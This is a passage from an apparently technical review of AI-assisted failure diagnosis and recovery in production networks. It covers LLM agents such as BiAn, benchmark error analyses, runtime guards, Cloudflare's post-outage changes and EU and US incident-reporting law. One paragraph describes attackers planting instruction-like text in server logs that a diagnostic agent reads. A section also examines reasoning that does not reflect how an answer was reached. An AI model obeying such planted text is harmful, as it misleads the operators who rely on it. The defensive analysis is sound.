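The best evidence from daily operation comes from *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes BiAn, a system that had been helping Alibaba Cloud's operators for ten months. In a typical week, automatic rules resolve 2,377 anomalies in that network and leave 202 incidents to people.

For each incident, the monitoring system preselects six suspicious devices. BiAn's agents summarise the alerts from 11 monitoring tools for each device, then check the summaries for seven kinds of anomaly, such as congestion or a link that keeps failing and recovering. Another agent scores the devices. If the scores do not clearly single out one device, BiAn drops the least suspicious ones and ranks the rest, adding a map of the network connections and a timeline of events. It runs this step three times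 and averages the rankings, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

BiAn with Qwen2.5 ranked the faulty device first in 95.5% of 357 past incidents. Choosing the device with the most alerts was right in 86.3%. Wang and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models, which scored between 93.2% and 95.7%. All of these models are now old, but newer ones could improve only slightly on these scores. Accuracy fell below 90% for high-risk incidents.

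Counting alerts works much better here than one would expect from the misleading alarms in Cloudflare's outage. One likely reason is that BiAn only has to name the device that broke. In one incident it correctly picked a device that turned out to have a failed line card. Isolating such a device restores service, but someone still has to find out why the card failed and whether other cards will fail too.

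With BiAn, operators took 20.5% less time on average to find the faulty device, and 55.2% less in high-risk incidents. BiAn needs less than 30 seconds, so reading and checking probably take up much of the remaining time. The comparison is not entirely fair, because on-call operators worked without BiAn while others used it in a shadow role. Operators took turns with the systems, but those in the shadow role could concentrate on the diagnosis because they did not have to coordinate the response to a live incident.

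*LogPilot* describes another production system, which diagnoses alerts from online services at Volcano Engine Cloud in under a minute for about seven cents each. The system identified the exact cause about 55% more often than earlier methods, but this relative gain does not show how often it was right.

### Fixed procedures and free investigation

BiAn and QoEReasoner follow procedures set by their designers, but Lu and colleagues found that agents with more freedom did better. They tested nine agent frameworks on 500 failures from RCABench, a benchmark built on a train-booking application made up of many small services that call one another. Using the same model, Qwen3.5-plus from February 2026, the four general-purpose frameworks identified the right service in 65.2% to 79.6% of cases, while the five designed for root-cause analysis did so in 42.6% to 53.4%.

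Scores also depended on the model. ThinkDepth.ai, one of the general-purpose frameworks, scored 79.2% with Qwen and 90.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The difference was largest for faults that had passed through several services before causing an alarm. Sonnet cost $4.64 per case, compared with $0.21 for Qwen.

Wang and colleagues found the opposite when they let the agents in an early version of BiAn plan freely. The agents repeated the same actions, failed to stop when they should have, and accumulated so much text that their performance fell. Newer models may handle this freedom better. The three best frameworks in Lu's study also processed at least 1.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per case, about twice as many as any of the specialised ones, so their better results may be partly or wholly due to the extra computation.

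QoEReasoner outperforming RCA-Agent does not settle the question either, because RCA-Agent was also among the weaker systems on RCABench, at 46.6%. It did poorly there because it tends to commit to the first answer it can produce. A better test would be to run one of the strong general-purpose frameworks on the mobile sessions with access to the same knowledge base.

OpenRCA's results are hard to interpret for a related reason. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) identifies RCAFlow as the strongest earlier system on the benchmark's 335 cases. RCAFlow takes its knowledge from a file of procedural rules that comes with OpenRCA's agent. The file mixes investigation steps with information about faults and tools, so it is unclear which kind of content helps.

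### The right cause with the wrong evidence

A diagnosis can name the right cause without evidence that supports it, and the reasoning it gives may not be what produced the answer. Most scores cover only the named cause. To measure more than that, Lu and colleagues worked out the path of each fault from service to service and compared it with the path the agent reported:

Edge F1 = 2 · |*E* ∩ *E*\*| / (|*E*| + |*E*\*|)

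Here *E* is the set of links the agent reported, *E*\* the set of true links, and *E* ∩ *E*\* the links in both. A similar score, Node F1, compares the services on the two paths.

Suppose a fault spreads from storage to orders, from orders to payments, and from payments to the website. An agent reports that the fault went from storage straight to payments and to the website from there. The agent has named the right source and three of the four affected services, so its Node F1 is 0.86. Only one of its two links is real, so its Edge F1 is 2 · 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.4. An engineer who relied on this path would not look at the order service, where a missing timeout might have let a small storage problem bring down the website.

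Even when agents named the right service, their average Edge F1 never exceeded 0.67. Replacing Qwen with Sonnet in ThinkDepth.ai raised the share of correct answers by 10.8 percentage points but barely changed the Edge F1 of those answers. Lu and colleagues also cite OpenRCA 2.0, which annotates the steps of each failure and reports that 76.0% of agents identified a correct service and 61.5% followed a verified path. *DataTrace* (2026) calls such unsupported correct answers lucky guesses.

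QoEReasoner's results show the same gap. With GPT-5.2, it identified the right category in 47 of 70 sessions but the whole chain in only 28, so its explanation was partly wrong in about 40% of the sessions where it got the category right.

Experts' ratings do not reliably show whether a model's explanation is correct. Three experts jointly rated 50 of QoEReasoner's reports and gave them an average above 4 out of 5 for correctness, which seems high given its 67% accuracy on categories, though the samples may differ. Operators using BiAn rarely called an explanation unhelpful, even when the top-ranked device was wrong. In the study by Rezaei and colleagues, a more detailed prompt raised the usefulness rating of the SHAP explanations from 3.77 to 4.38 out of 5, while correctness rose by only one rating in 80.

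### Errors in the investigation

Lu and colleagues examined all 154 wrong diagnoses that ThinkDepth.ai made on RCABench, 50 with Sonnet and 104 with Qwen. Some of the most common errors were:

| Error | Sonnet | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Did not compare the data with a healthy period | 26.0% | 51.9% |
| Did not test a claimed link between two services | 54.0% | 68.3% |
| Did not check the resources or status of a named machine or service | 34.0% | 63.5% |
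| Took silence or missing data as a sign of health | 30.0% | 44.2% |
| Blamed the loudest anomaly | 42.0% | 32.7% |
| Misread what a measurement meant | 86.0% | 61.5% |
| Kept an early hypothesis despite contrary evidence | 28.0% | 34.6% |
| Reported a fault state outside the permitted list | 82.0% | 20.2% |

A service that has crashed completely sends no error messages, so a search for errors finds nothing and the service can be mistaken for a healthy one. Misreading a measurement often meant confusing the service that makes a request with the one that answers it, which reverses the apparent direction of the fault.

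The percentages can make Sonnet look worse than it was, because it failed less than half as often as Qwen. Sonnet misread measurements in 43 runs and Qwen in 64. Sonnet did worse only in reporting fault states outside the permitted list, which it did in 41 runs and Qwen in 21. Some of these errors may be failures to follow the answer format, but an engineer still cannot verify a state that the system does not define.

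On another benchmark, wrong diagnoses contained an average of 3.29 kinds of error, compared with 0.71 for correct ones. Failed runs also tended to take more steps than successful ones, so an unusually long investigation is a reason to doubt the diagnosis.

The researchers turned this list into extra instructions and tools, the same ones that led the agent to the slow disk. These raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in all 14 combinations of benchmark, framework and model they tried, but did not significantly reduce misread measurements. Reminding an agent to look at more evidence evidently works better than reminding it to understand that evidence.

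An agent's success also depends partly on chance. One agent, using the model Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, investigated the same 400 incidents five times. It was right 43.5% of the time on average, but found the right cause at least once in 62.3% of the incidents. In at least 18.8% of the incidents, it was therefore right in some runs and wrong in others. An engineer can easily repeat an important investigation, and disagreement between the runs is a useful warning that an answer may be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

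### Does the stated reasoning produce the answer?

A language model's explanation of an answer can differ from how it reached that answer. The agents in Lu's study described the path of a fault only after the investigation, in reply to a final prompt, and they did not have to support the links they reported with any query. Such a summary may leave out what decided the answer.

Engineers can partly check a model's answer by testing whether it follows from the model's reasoning. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) uses a judging module that rejects an answer if it contradicts the written derivation or rests only on the user's stated belief, even if the answer is correct. This would be useful during an outage like Cloudflare's, where engineers suspected an attack and an agent might have agreed with them. But a model that has picked the wrong router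 for a bad reason can still write a consistent derivation, and the judge would accept it.

An agent's queries are harder to fake than its written explanation. In Lu's study, Sonnet followed up at least some of the relevant evidence from its previous result in 54.3% of steps, and Qwen did so in 24.9%. If an agent cites a log entry but doesn't follow it up in later queries, that is reason to doubt that the entry influenced the diagnosis.

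A stronger test is to change the evidence. If an agent blames a router and cites its packet loss, an engineer can replace the logged loss with normal values and rerun the investigation several times. If the agent still blames the router just as often, either the packet loss was not the reason for the diagnosis or other evidence was sufficient without it. Removing that other evidence as well would help show which. At the prices in Lu's study, ten runs would cost between about $2 and $46.

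Wang and colleagues found that asking BiAn for an explanation did not change its accuracy but made its scores more decisive. In their illustration, scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three devices became 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. An operator who read the top score as the probability of being right would become more confident even though accuracy had not improved. Wang and colleagues also say it is hard to know in advance whether a correct ranking will come with a wrong explanation, and they leave checks of this for future work.

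### What logs and tools can verify

An engineer does not need to know how an agent reached its diagnosis if the claims in it can be checked independently. In an Alibaba incident that predates BiAn, operators suspected a router and confirmed it by tracing traffic through it. They could test an agent's diagnosis the same way. Bilal and colleagues recommend treating the record of an agent's queries and results as one of its main outputs, so that others can judge whether the evidence justifies the conclusion.

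This is a good answer to the worry about opacity when a claim concerns something that can still be measured, such as whether a router answers a probe, or something that a system outside the agent's control has recorded. It is weaker when the network kept no record. Some devices drop packets without raising an alert, and Wang and colleagues exclude such faults from BiAn's scope. Data also expires, and when Wang and colleagues added connection maps and timelines to BiAn, they could not use older incidents because the logs had not kept that information.

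Two pieces of evidence may also share a source. In QoEReasoner, the same neural network produces the likely category of the cause and the similarity measure used to find past cases. If its analysis of a session is wrong, both results can point to the same wrong cause, so their agreement does not confirm the diagnosis. The raw KPIs are a better check.

An attacker can also plant false evidence, which Bilal and colleagues list among the threats to such agents. For example, a web server may log the address a visitor requested, and the visitor can put any text in that address, including text that looks like an instruction to the agent. Looking up the log entry would confirm that the text is there but not that it is true.

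Claims about a learned controller are particularly hard to check. An agent may see in the logs that the controller chose a low bitrate after throughput dropped, and report that the drop caused the choice. Replaying the decision with the throughput restored would test this, but the replay requires a record of the controller's inputs. Without that record, the agent's explanation is one learned component's plausible but untested account of another.

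### When a group of agents fails

Systems such as BiAn divide the work among many agents, so explaining a wrong diagnosis requires finding which agent went wrong and at which step. With six devices, BiAn can produce up to 66 alert summaries and 42 anomaly checks per incident. Wang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 98.7% for the summaries, on four types of alert, and 98.6% for the checks. If an incident needed all of them and these rates applied throughout, it would contain about 1.4 errors on average. Since BiAn names the right device in 95.5% of incidents, most of these errors would have to be harmless. Finding an error is therefore not enough to show that it caused a wrong diagnosis.

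An engineer who reads back through the record of a failed diagnosis will often find a mistake that made no difference. To test whether it mattered, the engineer can correct the mistake and rerun only the later steps. If the right device now ranks first in most runs, the mistake was probably decisive. If the ranking stays the same, another agent may have made a second mistake that is enough by itself to cause the wrong ranking, in which case the engineer has to correct both.

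Sometimes no single agent causes a failure. Lu and colleagues compared the errors of six frameworks, each run with two models. Error patterns were more similar between models in the same framework (0.95 on a scale up to 1) than between frameworks (0.77). Replacing the model behind a failing agent may therefore leave the same kinds of error. For instance, a framework that never passes a healthy baseline to its agents will cause problems for any model.

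## Corrective action while the cause is uncertain

Users have bad service while engineers investigate, so operators often have to act on a suspected cause. Remedies differ in how much an engineer must know before using them and in how much damage they do if the suspicion is wrong.

### What each remedy requires

| Action | What the engineer has to know | Cost of a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back a recent change | When the trouble began and what changed shortly before | The failure continues, and the operator loses the change, including any security fix in it |
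| Switch to a fallback | Which component to take out, and whether the fallback works under present conditions | The failure continues, and service drops to the fallback's level |
| Restrict the controller's outputs | Which outputs are harmful in which states | The limits block good decisions |
| Filter the inputs | Which readings are false | The filter discards true readings of an unusual event |
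| Retrain | Which examples the model lacked, and whether the new data is sound | The new model may do worse in normal conditions or learn the fault |
| Change the objective | Whether the controller did what its reward encouraged | Behaviour changes everywhere, with new failures to find |

Rollback requires the least knowledge of the cause. In Google's post-mortems, new programs and configurations triggered about two thirds of the outages, so rollback is a sensible first attempt. An operator can also undo a rollback or a fallback within minutes if it doesn't help.

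Retraining on a wrong diagnosis can turn a temporary fault into a lasting one. The invented player update reports download speeds at an eighth of their true value. If engineers blame the controller and retrain it on those sessions, it learns that it can stream video at nearly 8 megabits per second when the reported speed is 1. Service improves until somebody corrects the unit error. The controller then receives true speeds, picks bitrates up to eight times too high, and causes stalls.

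Changing the objective would be just as risky here. A larger reward for picture quality would push the controller towards higher bitrates despite the low reported speeds, but viewers whose links are actually slow would get more stalls. Retraining works better when engineers know which conditions the model handles badly, as when Agua's concepts were used to choose sessions for retraining Gelato.

### A rule for acting early

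Let *p* be the probability that a component is at fault, *H* the harm that disabling it would avoid if it is, and *C* the cost of doing without it. Disabling the component is worthwhile on average if

*p* · *H* > *C*

With *p* = 0.3, *H* = 100 and *C* = 10, the expected benefit is 30 and the cost is 10, so the operator should disable the component even though it is probably not the cause. The same decision holds for any *p* above *C*/*H*, which is 0.1 here. More evidence could change the decision only by bringing *p* below 0.1.

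Investigating is still worthwhile because a component that did not cause the failure can go back into service. Suppose the harm from leaving a faulty component on and the loss from disabling a component both build up evenly over ten hours, and an investigation takes two. The average total loss is 8.4 if engineers leave the component on until they have the result, 4.4 if they disable it at once and restore it if it is not at fault, and 10 if they leave it off throughout. The 4.4 figure assumes that engineers can still investigate a disabled component, so they should save its logs and state before disabling it.

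The ranking methods described earlier give a rough estimate of *p*. NetCause's top-ranked candidate was a true root cause in 35.5% of incidents. If isolating a true cause stops the harm, isolating the top-ranked candidate is worthwhile when *H* is at least about three times *C*. An agent's confidence score is a poor substitute for *p* unless someone has compared such scores with how often the agent was right.

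The rule fails if the fallback has the same weakness as the component it replaces. A hand-written bitrate controller would also pick low bitrates if the speed reported to it were an eighth of the true speed. *p* can also be hard to define. For example, when two xApps conflict, switching off either one restores throughput, although neither is faulty.

A more common problem is that the rule covers only the current incident. A rollback may restore service without removing the root cause. Cloudflare's traffic recovered once its machines had an older feature file, but the faulty database query remained. An operator who closes the case at that point can expect the failure to return with a later change.

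Recovery after a rollback does not prove that the change caused the failure. Early in Cloudflare's outage, the network recovered by itself whenever a good configuration file arrived, so an unrelated action taken at the right moment would have seemed to work. A better test is to reapply the change on a few machines and see whether the failure returns.

### Finding a controller's bad conditions in advance

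Disabling a controller gives up its benefits in all the conditions it handles well. Restricting its outputs only in risky states keeps more of those benefits, but requires knowing those states beforehand. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) presents ReGuard, which searches for risky states and then builds a guard around the unchanged controller.

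A search for the lowest reward would mostly find outages in which every controller fails. ReGuard therefore looks for high regret, the gap between what the controller achieves and what was possible under the same conditions:

*R*(*e*) = *J*(π\*; *e*) − *J*(π; *e*)

Here *e* is a sequence of network conditions, *J* the expected total reward, π the controller, and π\* the best available reference method for that sequence. A second learning system chooses the conditions step by step and receives the regret as its reward. The operator sets limits, such as a maximum packet loss, to keep the conditions realistic.

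Hè and colleagues tested three controllers against reference methods. Sage controls congestion, and its references are BBR, Cubic and NewReno, which are widely used hand-written methods. Each method runs in its own emulated network, and the links in every network change in the same way at the same moment. Park assigns incoming jobs to servers, and its references include a rule that picks the server likely to finish the job first. For Pensieve, the streaming controller that Metis converted into a decision tree, the reference tries every sequence of bitrates for the next few chunks and keeps the best.

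Pensieve's reference calculates its choices from the bandwidth that the search has already set for those chunks. A real controller cannot know future bandwidth, so part of Pensieve's regret is unavoidable.

Hè and colleagues prove that the regret of the scenario they find is within ε + δ of the worst possible. Here ε is how far the search falls short of its own optimum, and δ is how far the practical reference falls short of the best one in the worst scenario. A large regret is solid evidence of a weakness, but because neither ε nor δ is known in practice, a small regret may only mean that the search did badly.

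The table shows the average gaps between each controller and its reference. Pensieve's gaps are on a logarithmic scale, where a difference of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Controller | Normal conditions | Found by best other search | Found by ReGuard | Share removed by first guard | Left after three rounds in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 1.09 | 4.00 | 4.84 | 85.0% | 1.24 |
| Sage | 1.7% | 40.7% | 63.8% | 80.0% | 3.8% |
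| Park | 0.3% | 7.1% | 43.5% | 79.1% | 2.4% |

For Pensieve and Sage, the best alternative to the trained search was drawing conditions at random, so an operator who cannot train a search system could still find serious weaknesses. The paper also gives Park's starting gap in the repeated rounds as 33.5%, without explaining why this differs from 43.5%.

### How the guard intervenes

To build the guard, ReGuard compares the controller's decisions with those of the reference in the high-regret scenarios. It labels a state "back off" if the controller was too aggressive, "push harder" if it was too cautious, and "abstain" if the regret is small or the right direction is unclear. A rule learner then turns the labelled states into short conditions on the controller's inputs, with thresholds taken from normal operation.

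When many small jobs followed a few large ones, Park sent 97.3% of the small jobs to slow servers while fast ones were idle. One of the learned rules marks a state as risky if the incoming job is small, load is uneven, slow server 1 has a backlog and fast server 9 would still have little work after taking the job. Other rules then specify which servers are allowed, and the guard picks the one among them that Park rates highest.

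For Pensieve, the guard sets a minimum and a maximum bitrate, and for Sage it raises or lowers the sending rate by a fixed step. If no rule applies, the guard leaves the controller's choice unchanged. ReGuard then repeats the search against the protected controller and learns a new set of rules from all the examples so far.

The first guard also reduced the gap under normal conditions, by 19% to 36%. Retraining on difficult conditions often widened that gap, in the worst cases by 24% for Pensieve and 81% for Park, and made Sage's about 15 times as large. These results are good evidence for trying a guard before retraining when the fault affects only a few states.

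The guard was less reliable against conditions found by other methods. It removed 98.5% of Sage's gap on one such set, but only 22% of Pensieve's and 36% of Park's on scenarios from a method called Indago. The experiments varied bandwidth, loss, delay and workload but kept the controllers' measurements correct. The guard reads the same inputs as the controller, so a broken buffer counter could keep a needed rule from applying or trigger a rule in a harmless state.

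### Turning explanations into blocking rules

An intrusion detector's output may lead to restrictions on users, whereas a guard limits what a learned component can do. The detector scores how suspicious traffic is, but the score does not specify what to block. *xNIDS* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2023) turns explanations of the detector's alarms into firewall rules.

A detector's score can depend on earlier packets, so xNIDS first looks for a short history of packets that reproduces the score almost exactly. It alters the inputs in that history, with more weight on recent ones, and fits a linear surrogate that selects a few groups of related features. It then counts how often each address, port and protocol occurs to decide whether a rule should cover one connection, one machine or many.

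The operator chooses how forceful the rules should be. The passive setting blocks only suspicious connections, the aggressive setting blocks whole machines, and the assertive setting keeps whichever scope the analysis suggested. Wei and colleagues found that, on average, the passive setting blocked 74.3% of malicious traffic, the aggressive one 97.3% and the assertive one 95.7%. The passive setting also blocked 0.32% of harmless traffic, and the assertive one about 1.5%.

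These averages don't show what happens when the detector is wrong. Wei and colleagues list three kinds of false alarm, with 219,003 harmless samples in total, and the rules blocked 98.8% of those samples. A faithful explanation of a false alarm describes the features that led to the mistake, so the resulting rule blocks harmless traffic.

The largest group, 137,583 samples, was harmless traffic from infected machines. Narrower rules that blocked only the attack connections reduced the number of blocked samples in this group from 136,425 to zero. The detector still raised these same false alarms, so the change protected users but did not fix the model. The other two groups required retraining, which cut blocked samples by 65% for harmless traffic disturbed by an unstable network and by 97% for kinds of traffic new to the detector.

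Wei and colleagues did not separately measure the damage done when the detector is right but the explanation is wrong. If the explanation identifies an irrelevant port, a firewall rule based on it may miss the attack. If it identifies an address shared by 500 office workers, a rule against that address cuts all of them off. One of the paper's example rules, against a machine that scans the network, stays in force for as long as the firewall allows. A short expiry time would limit the damage from a mistake, and so would a trial in which the firewall records what it would have blocked.

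*Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) proposes explanations that match security analysts' own knowledge. This could make it easier for a person to reject a bad explanation before it becomes a rule.

### Fallback in mobile networks

Under 3GPP's approach, an operator can act on a learned radio function without diagnosing the failure. A 3GPP draft defines deactivation as disabling a function's ability to run its model. Fallback also replaces the model with a conventional method. A management function makes these decisions, and it can also select another model or trigger retraining.

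Huang and colleagues describe how this works when a phone predicts its channel state information (CSI). Phones normally report CSI every 40 to 160 milliseconds, by which time the channel may have changed, so the model predicts it 4 or 8 milliseconds ahead. Release 19 has three ways to monitor the prediction:

| Type | What the phone sends | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One bit, set after the quality score stays below a threshold for *N* checks in a row | The phone, using the base station's threshold |
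| 2 | The predicted CSI and the measured CSI | The base station |
| 3 | The quality score | The base station |

Type 1 indicates to the base station that the prediction is bad but not why. The network can then send a small update to the model, return to an earlier version or go back to conventional reporting. The update works only if the model can adapt to present conditions, and returning to an earlier version works only if the newer one introduced the problem. Conventional reporting depends on neither condition. Giving up prediction matters little for a phone lying on a table, whose channel changes slowly, and more for one in a moving car.

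A larger *N* prevents needless switching but delays the response. If a healthy model fell below the threshold in 10% of checks and the checks were independent, the probability of three failures in a row would be 1 in 1,000. Successive measurements of a radio channel tend to be similar, so false alarms would be more common than that.

Type 2 monitoring gives engineers the most information but uses the most radio capacity, and Huang and colleagues say it is still mainly for debugging. An operator could use type 1 routinely and switch to type 2 once a problem appears.

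Kontes and colleagues point out that the network is responsible for performance in its area even when the model runs in the phone. When a model is split between the phone and the base station, both sides have to switch together, or one would send a compressed report that the other can no longer decode. A draft update to a 3GPP study includes limits on the delay and interruption from such procedures among the points to consider.

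### Cloudflare's changes after the outage

Cloudflare had a second global outage on 5 December 2025, when a change to a security tool disrupted 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. As in November, the change reached the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare already released new software gradually, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, but it did not do the same for configuration changes.

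Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), published on 1 May, reports that this work is complete. A new system called Snapstone packages a configuration change, such as a data file or a control setting, and releases it step by step. The team responsible for a service defines which measurements indicate success or failure. If these measurements get worse at any step, the system automatically restores the previous configuration.

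In another change, a program that cannot read a file now rejects it and keeps the last good one. For cases where no earlier file is available, engineers have decided in advance whether the service should "fail open", which lets traffic through with reduced functions, or "fail closed", which stops it. Bot detection fails open, so some bots would get through but customers' sites would stay online.

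Cloudflare says a repeat of November's faulty file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. This is the company's own assessment, but it is plausible because either measure could have contained that failure without anyone knowing about the database permissions or the query.

A gradual release offers protection but delays each new feature file, which the detector needs to keep up with attackers. A machine that keeps an old file may also run for days with outdated features unless an alarm reports the file's age.

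### Plausible but wrong outputs

Automatic rollback works best for failures that begin soon after a change and affect something the operator measures, such as crashes, error pages or a sharp drop in throughput. It is less useful against drift, where there may be no release to undo, or against a forecaster whose mistakes take six months to appear. A gradual release can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one session in 100,000 and the first step covers 100,000 sessions, there is a 37% chance that it affects none of them.

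The last good file is only as reliable as the check that accepted it. A feature file of normal size, with every column present but two of them swapped, would load without an error. The bot detector might then give 5% of human visitors a score just low enough for customers to block them, while no program crashes and the scores look ordinary. Cloudflare's older proxy had a more obvious version of this problem in November, when it produced scores of zero. A check on the distribution of scores would catch those zeros at once, but it could easily miss wrong scores for 5% of visitors.

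A rise in blocked requests is also ambiguous, since wrong scores or an attack could cause it. Gradual release can help distinguish them if the operator compares similar customers with and without the new file at the same time. An attack should affect both groups, while a bad file affects only the customers who have it. Cloudflare releases software to customers on its free plan first, so for a release in that order the right comparison is with free customers who still have the old version.

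If both groups have the same fault, comparing them won't reveal it, and the operator needs independent evidence of the right answer. For example, a bot detector could take a small random sample of the visitors it would normally block and give them a puzzle that people can solve and most bots cannot. If many of them solve it, the detector's scores are probably wrong, even if every file loaded correctly and every server is running.

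## Who must account for a failure, and on what evidence

After restoring service, an operator may have to explain the failure to a regulator. The report can be due before engineers know the cause, and the operator may not hold the records that would show it.

### What the reporting rules require

Article 23 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), a cybersecurity law usually called NIS2, sets out what operators must report after a significant incident. It covers faults as well as attacks, because any event that compromises the availability of a service can count as an incident. An operator must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident and a fuller notification, with a first assessment, within 72 hours. The final report is due a month after the notification and must give the type of threat or the "root cause that is likely to have triggered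 the incident", in the wording reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

That phrase combines two things that engineers distinguish. After an outage like Cloudflare's, a report could name the change in database permissions and arguably comply, although the faulty query and the missing check on file size would matter more for prevention. Because the phrase includes "likely", an operator can report a cause it has not proved. If the incident is still going on after a month, the operator must submit a progress report then and the final report within a month of finishing its handling of the incident. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would simplify parts of NIS2 if lawmakers adopt it.

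In the United States, *Disruptions to Communications* (eCFR, Title 47, Part 4) requires most telephone and wireless providers to notify the FCC within 120 minutes of discovering a large outage, send an initial report within 72 hours and send a final report within 30 days. The person who files the final report must swear that it is true. A common threshold for reporting is an outage of at least 30 minutes that potentially affects 900,000 user-minutes, for example 30,000 users for half an hour.

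The regulation uses the term "root cause" only for undersea cables, and qualifies it with "if known". For other outages, the final report must contain "all pertinent information" and use a template approved by the FCC. The FCC's manual has separate entries for direct cause and root cause, but these are part of the FCC's reporting system, not the regulation.

Operators must notify affected emergency call centres much sooner, within 30 minutes of discovering an outage. They must share what they know, including the "best-known cause" if they have one. Half an hour into Cloudflare's outage, the best-known cause could well have been an attack, although there was no attack.

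Some failures of learned components would never reach the FCC. The regulation defines an outage as a significant degradation in users' ability to establish and maintain a channel of communications. A controller that halves download speeds across a city may fall outside this definition as long as calls and connections still work. The reports are also presumed confidential, and the government agencies with direct access to them may publish only anonymous totals that combine data from at least four providers. Outsiders therefore can't use the reports to find out how often learned components are involved in outages.

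The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, and Article 14 requires that people can oversee them effectively. Article 73 requires the "provider", the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, to report serious incidents. An operator that buys the system is normally its "deployer".

According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. This requires less evidence than finding a root cause, so a provider may have to report that its model probably contributed to a failure before anyone knows why the model behaved as it did.

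| Rule | First report | Final report | What it must say about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, Article 23 | Early warning within 24 hours | One month after the 72-hour notification | Type of threat or likely root cause |
| US rules, most providers | Notification within 120 minutes | 30 days after discovery | All pertinent information |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Within 15 days, or sooner for the gravest incidents | No fixed date if the first report was incomplete | Findings of the provider's investigation |

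The 15-day limit falls to 10 days if somebody has died. It falls to two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains.

The European Commission has also published draft guidance on Article 73 and a reporting template. According to another law firm, Hunton, the draft counts misclassifications, unexpected behaviour and significant drops in accuracy as possible malfunctions. Drift could therefore lead to a reportable incident if the harm is serious enough. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act as vague on that point.

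The duties may also overlap. If a provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting obligations under another EU law, Article 73 limits its notifications to breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. An operator that builds its own model might then have to report an ordinary outage only under NIS2, if authorities accept the NIS2 obligations as equivalent.

### When a network component counts as high-risk

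Point 2 of the Act's Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, among other sectors. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this narrowly. The component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that would injure people or damage property. A member state must also have identified the operator as critical under a separate directive on the resilience of critical entities.

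The draft's example of a high-risk system in digital infrastructure is one that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The draft lists network optimisation, network load prediction and trouble ticket handling as not high-risk, and it excludes systems used solely for cybersecurity. On this reading, nearly all bitrate controllers, traffic-steering xApps, KPI forecasters and intrusion detectors would fall outside the Act's logging, oversight and incident duties.

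Some cases remain uncertain. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that a component with no safety function can also qualify if its failure would endanger health, safety or property. A radio controller that drops emergency calls might meet that description. But the draft's chapter on critical infrastructure accepts only six listed safety functions, and its discussion of traffic-flow software treats an effect on service availability as insufficient.

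Predictive maintenance can be high-risk in some cases and not in others. Detecting worn parts whose failure could directly cause physical harm is one of the six functions. Yet the draft lists a maintenance predictor for roads as not high-risk, because other safeguards exist and the road system can function without it. A model that predicts failures of backup batteries at a base station could be classified either way, depending on what else protects the site.

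Suppliers also may not know whether their product is high-risk. The same product can be high-risk for one customer and not for another, and an operator doesn't have to tell a supplier that it is on a member state's list of critical entities, because these lists are sensitive. The draft suggests that suppliers can build to the high-risk requirements anyway, or that operators can demand compliance in their contracts without giving the reason.

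A supplier can't avoid the classification just by adding human review. Radio equipment may also become high-risk through the EU's product-safety laws.

The duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027, as the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) adds that the Act will not apply to most Annex III systems already in use by December 2027 unless their design changes significantly. For a model that its operator retrains every month, this exemption could depend on whether retraining counts as such a change.

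The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, and they are not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the final version is due by the end of 2026.

### Repairing a system without destroying the evidence

After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate it without delay and take corrective action. But under Article 73(6), it must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes". It does not need their permission, so once it has informed them, it can retrain a faulty model to see whether the fault disappears.

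It is less clear how the rule applies to an emergency repair. A rollback is meant to restore service, so it is arguably not an investigation. The rule also addresses the provider, but the operator usually performs the rollback. In addition, the rule concerns investigations that follow a report, which may come up to 15 days after the company becomes aware of the incident. By then the rollback is long finished. Latham & Watkins describe the draft guidance more broadly, as a ban on changes during the investigation that could affect later analysis, unless the authorities know of them. A cautious operator would assume that the ban could cover its own repairs.

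Evidence can also be lost when nobody touches the system, because many learned components change by themselves. A system that replaces its feature file every five minutes, as Cloudflare's did, would go through 4,320 files in 15 days, and investigators could examine the faulty one only if somebody had kept it.

Operators can avoid most of this conflict by copying a system before they repair it. A versioned snapshot contains the model's weights, its configuration, the software around it and recent inputs, labelled with the version that was running. Engineers compute the snapshot's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, and deposit it with somebody outside the team. They then roll back the live system and run their experiments on copies of the snapshot. An investigator who later computes the same hash can be confident that nobody has changed the snapshot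 since the deposit.

Storage is rarely an obstacle to preserving a model. The reduced link-failure model that Papry and colleagues tested has 5,800 parameters, which take up about 23 kilobytes at four bytes each. An operator that archives every release only has to record which version was running and save the inputs. Language-model agents are harder to preserve if another company hosts the model. The operator can keep the prompts, tool results and answers, but not the weights, and the host may withdraw that version before anyone asks to rerun the diagnosis.

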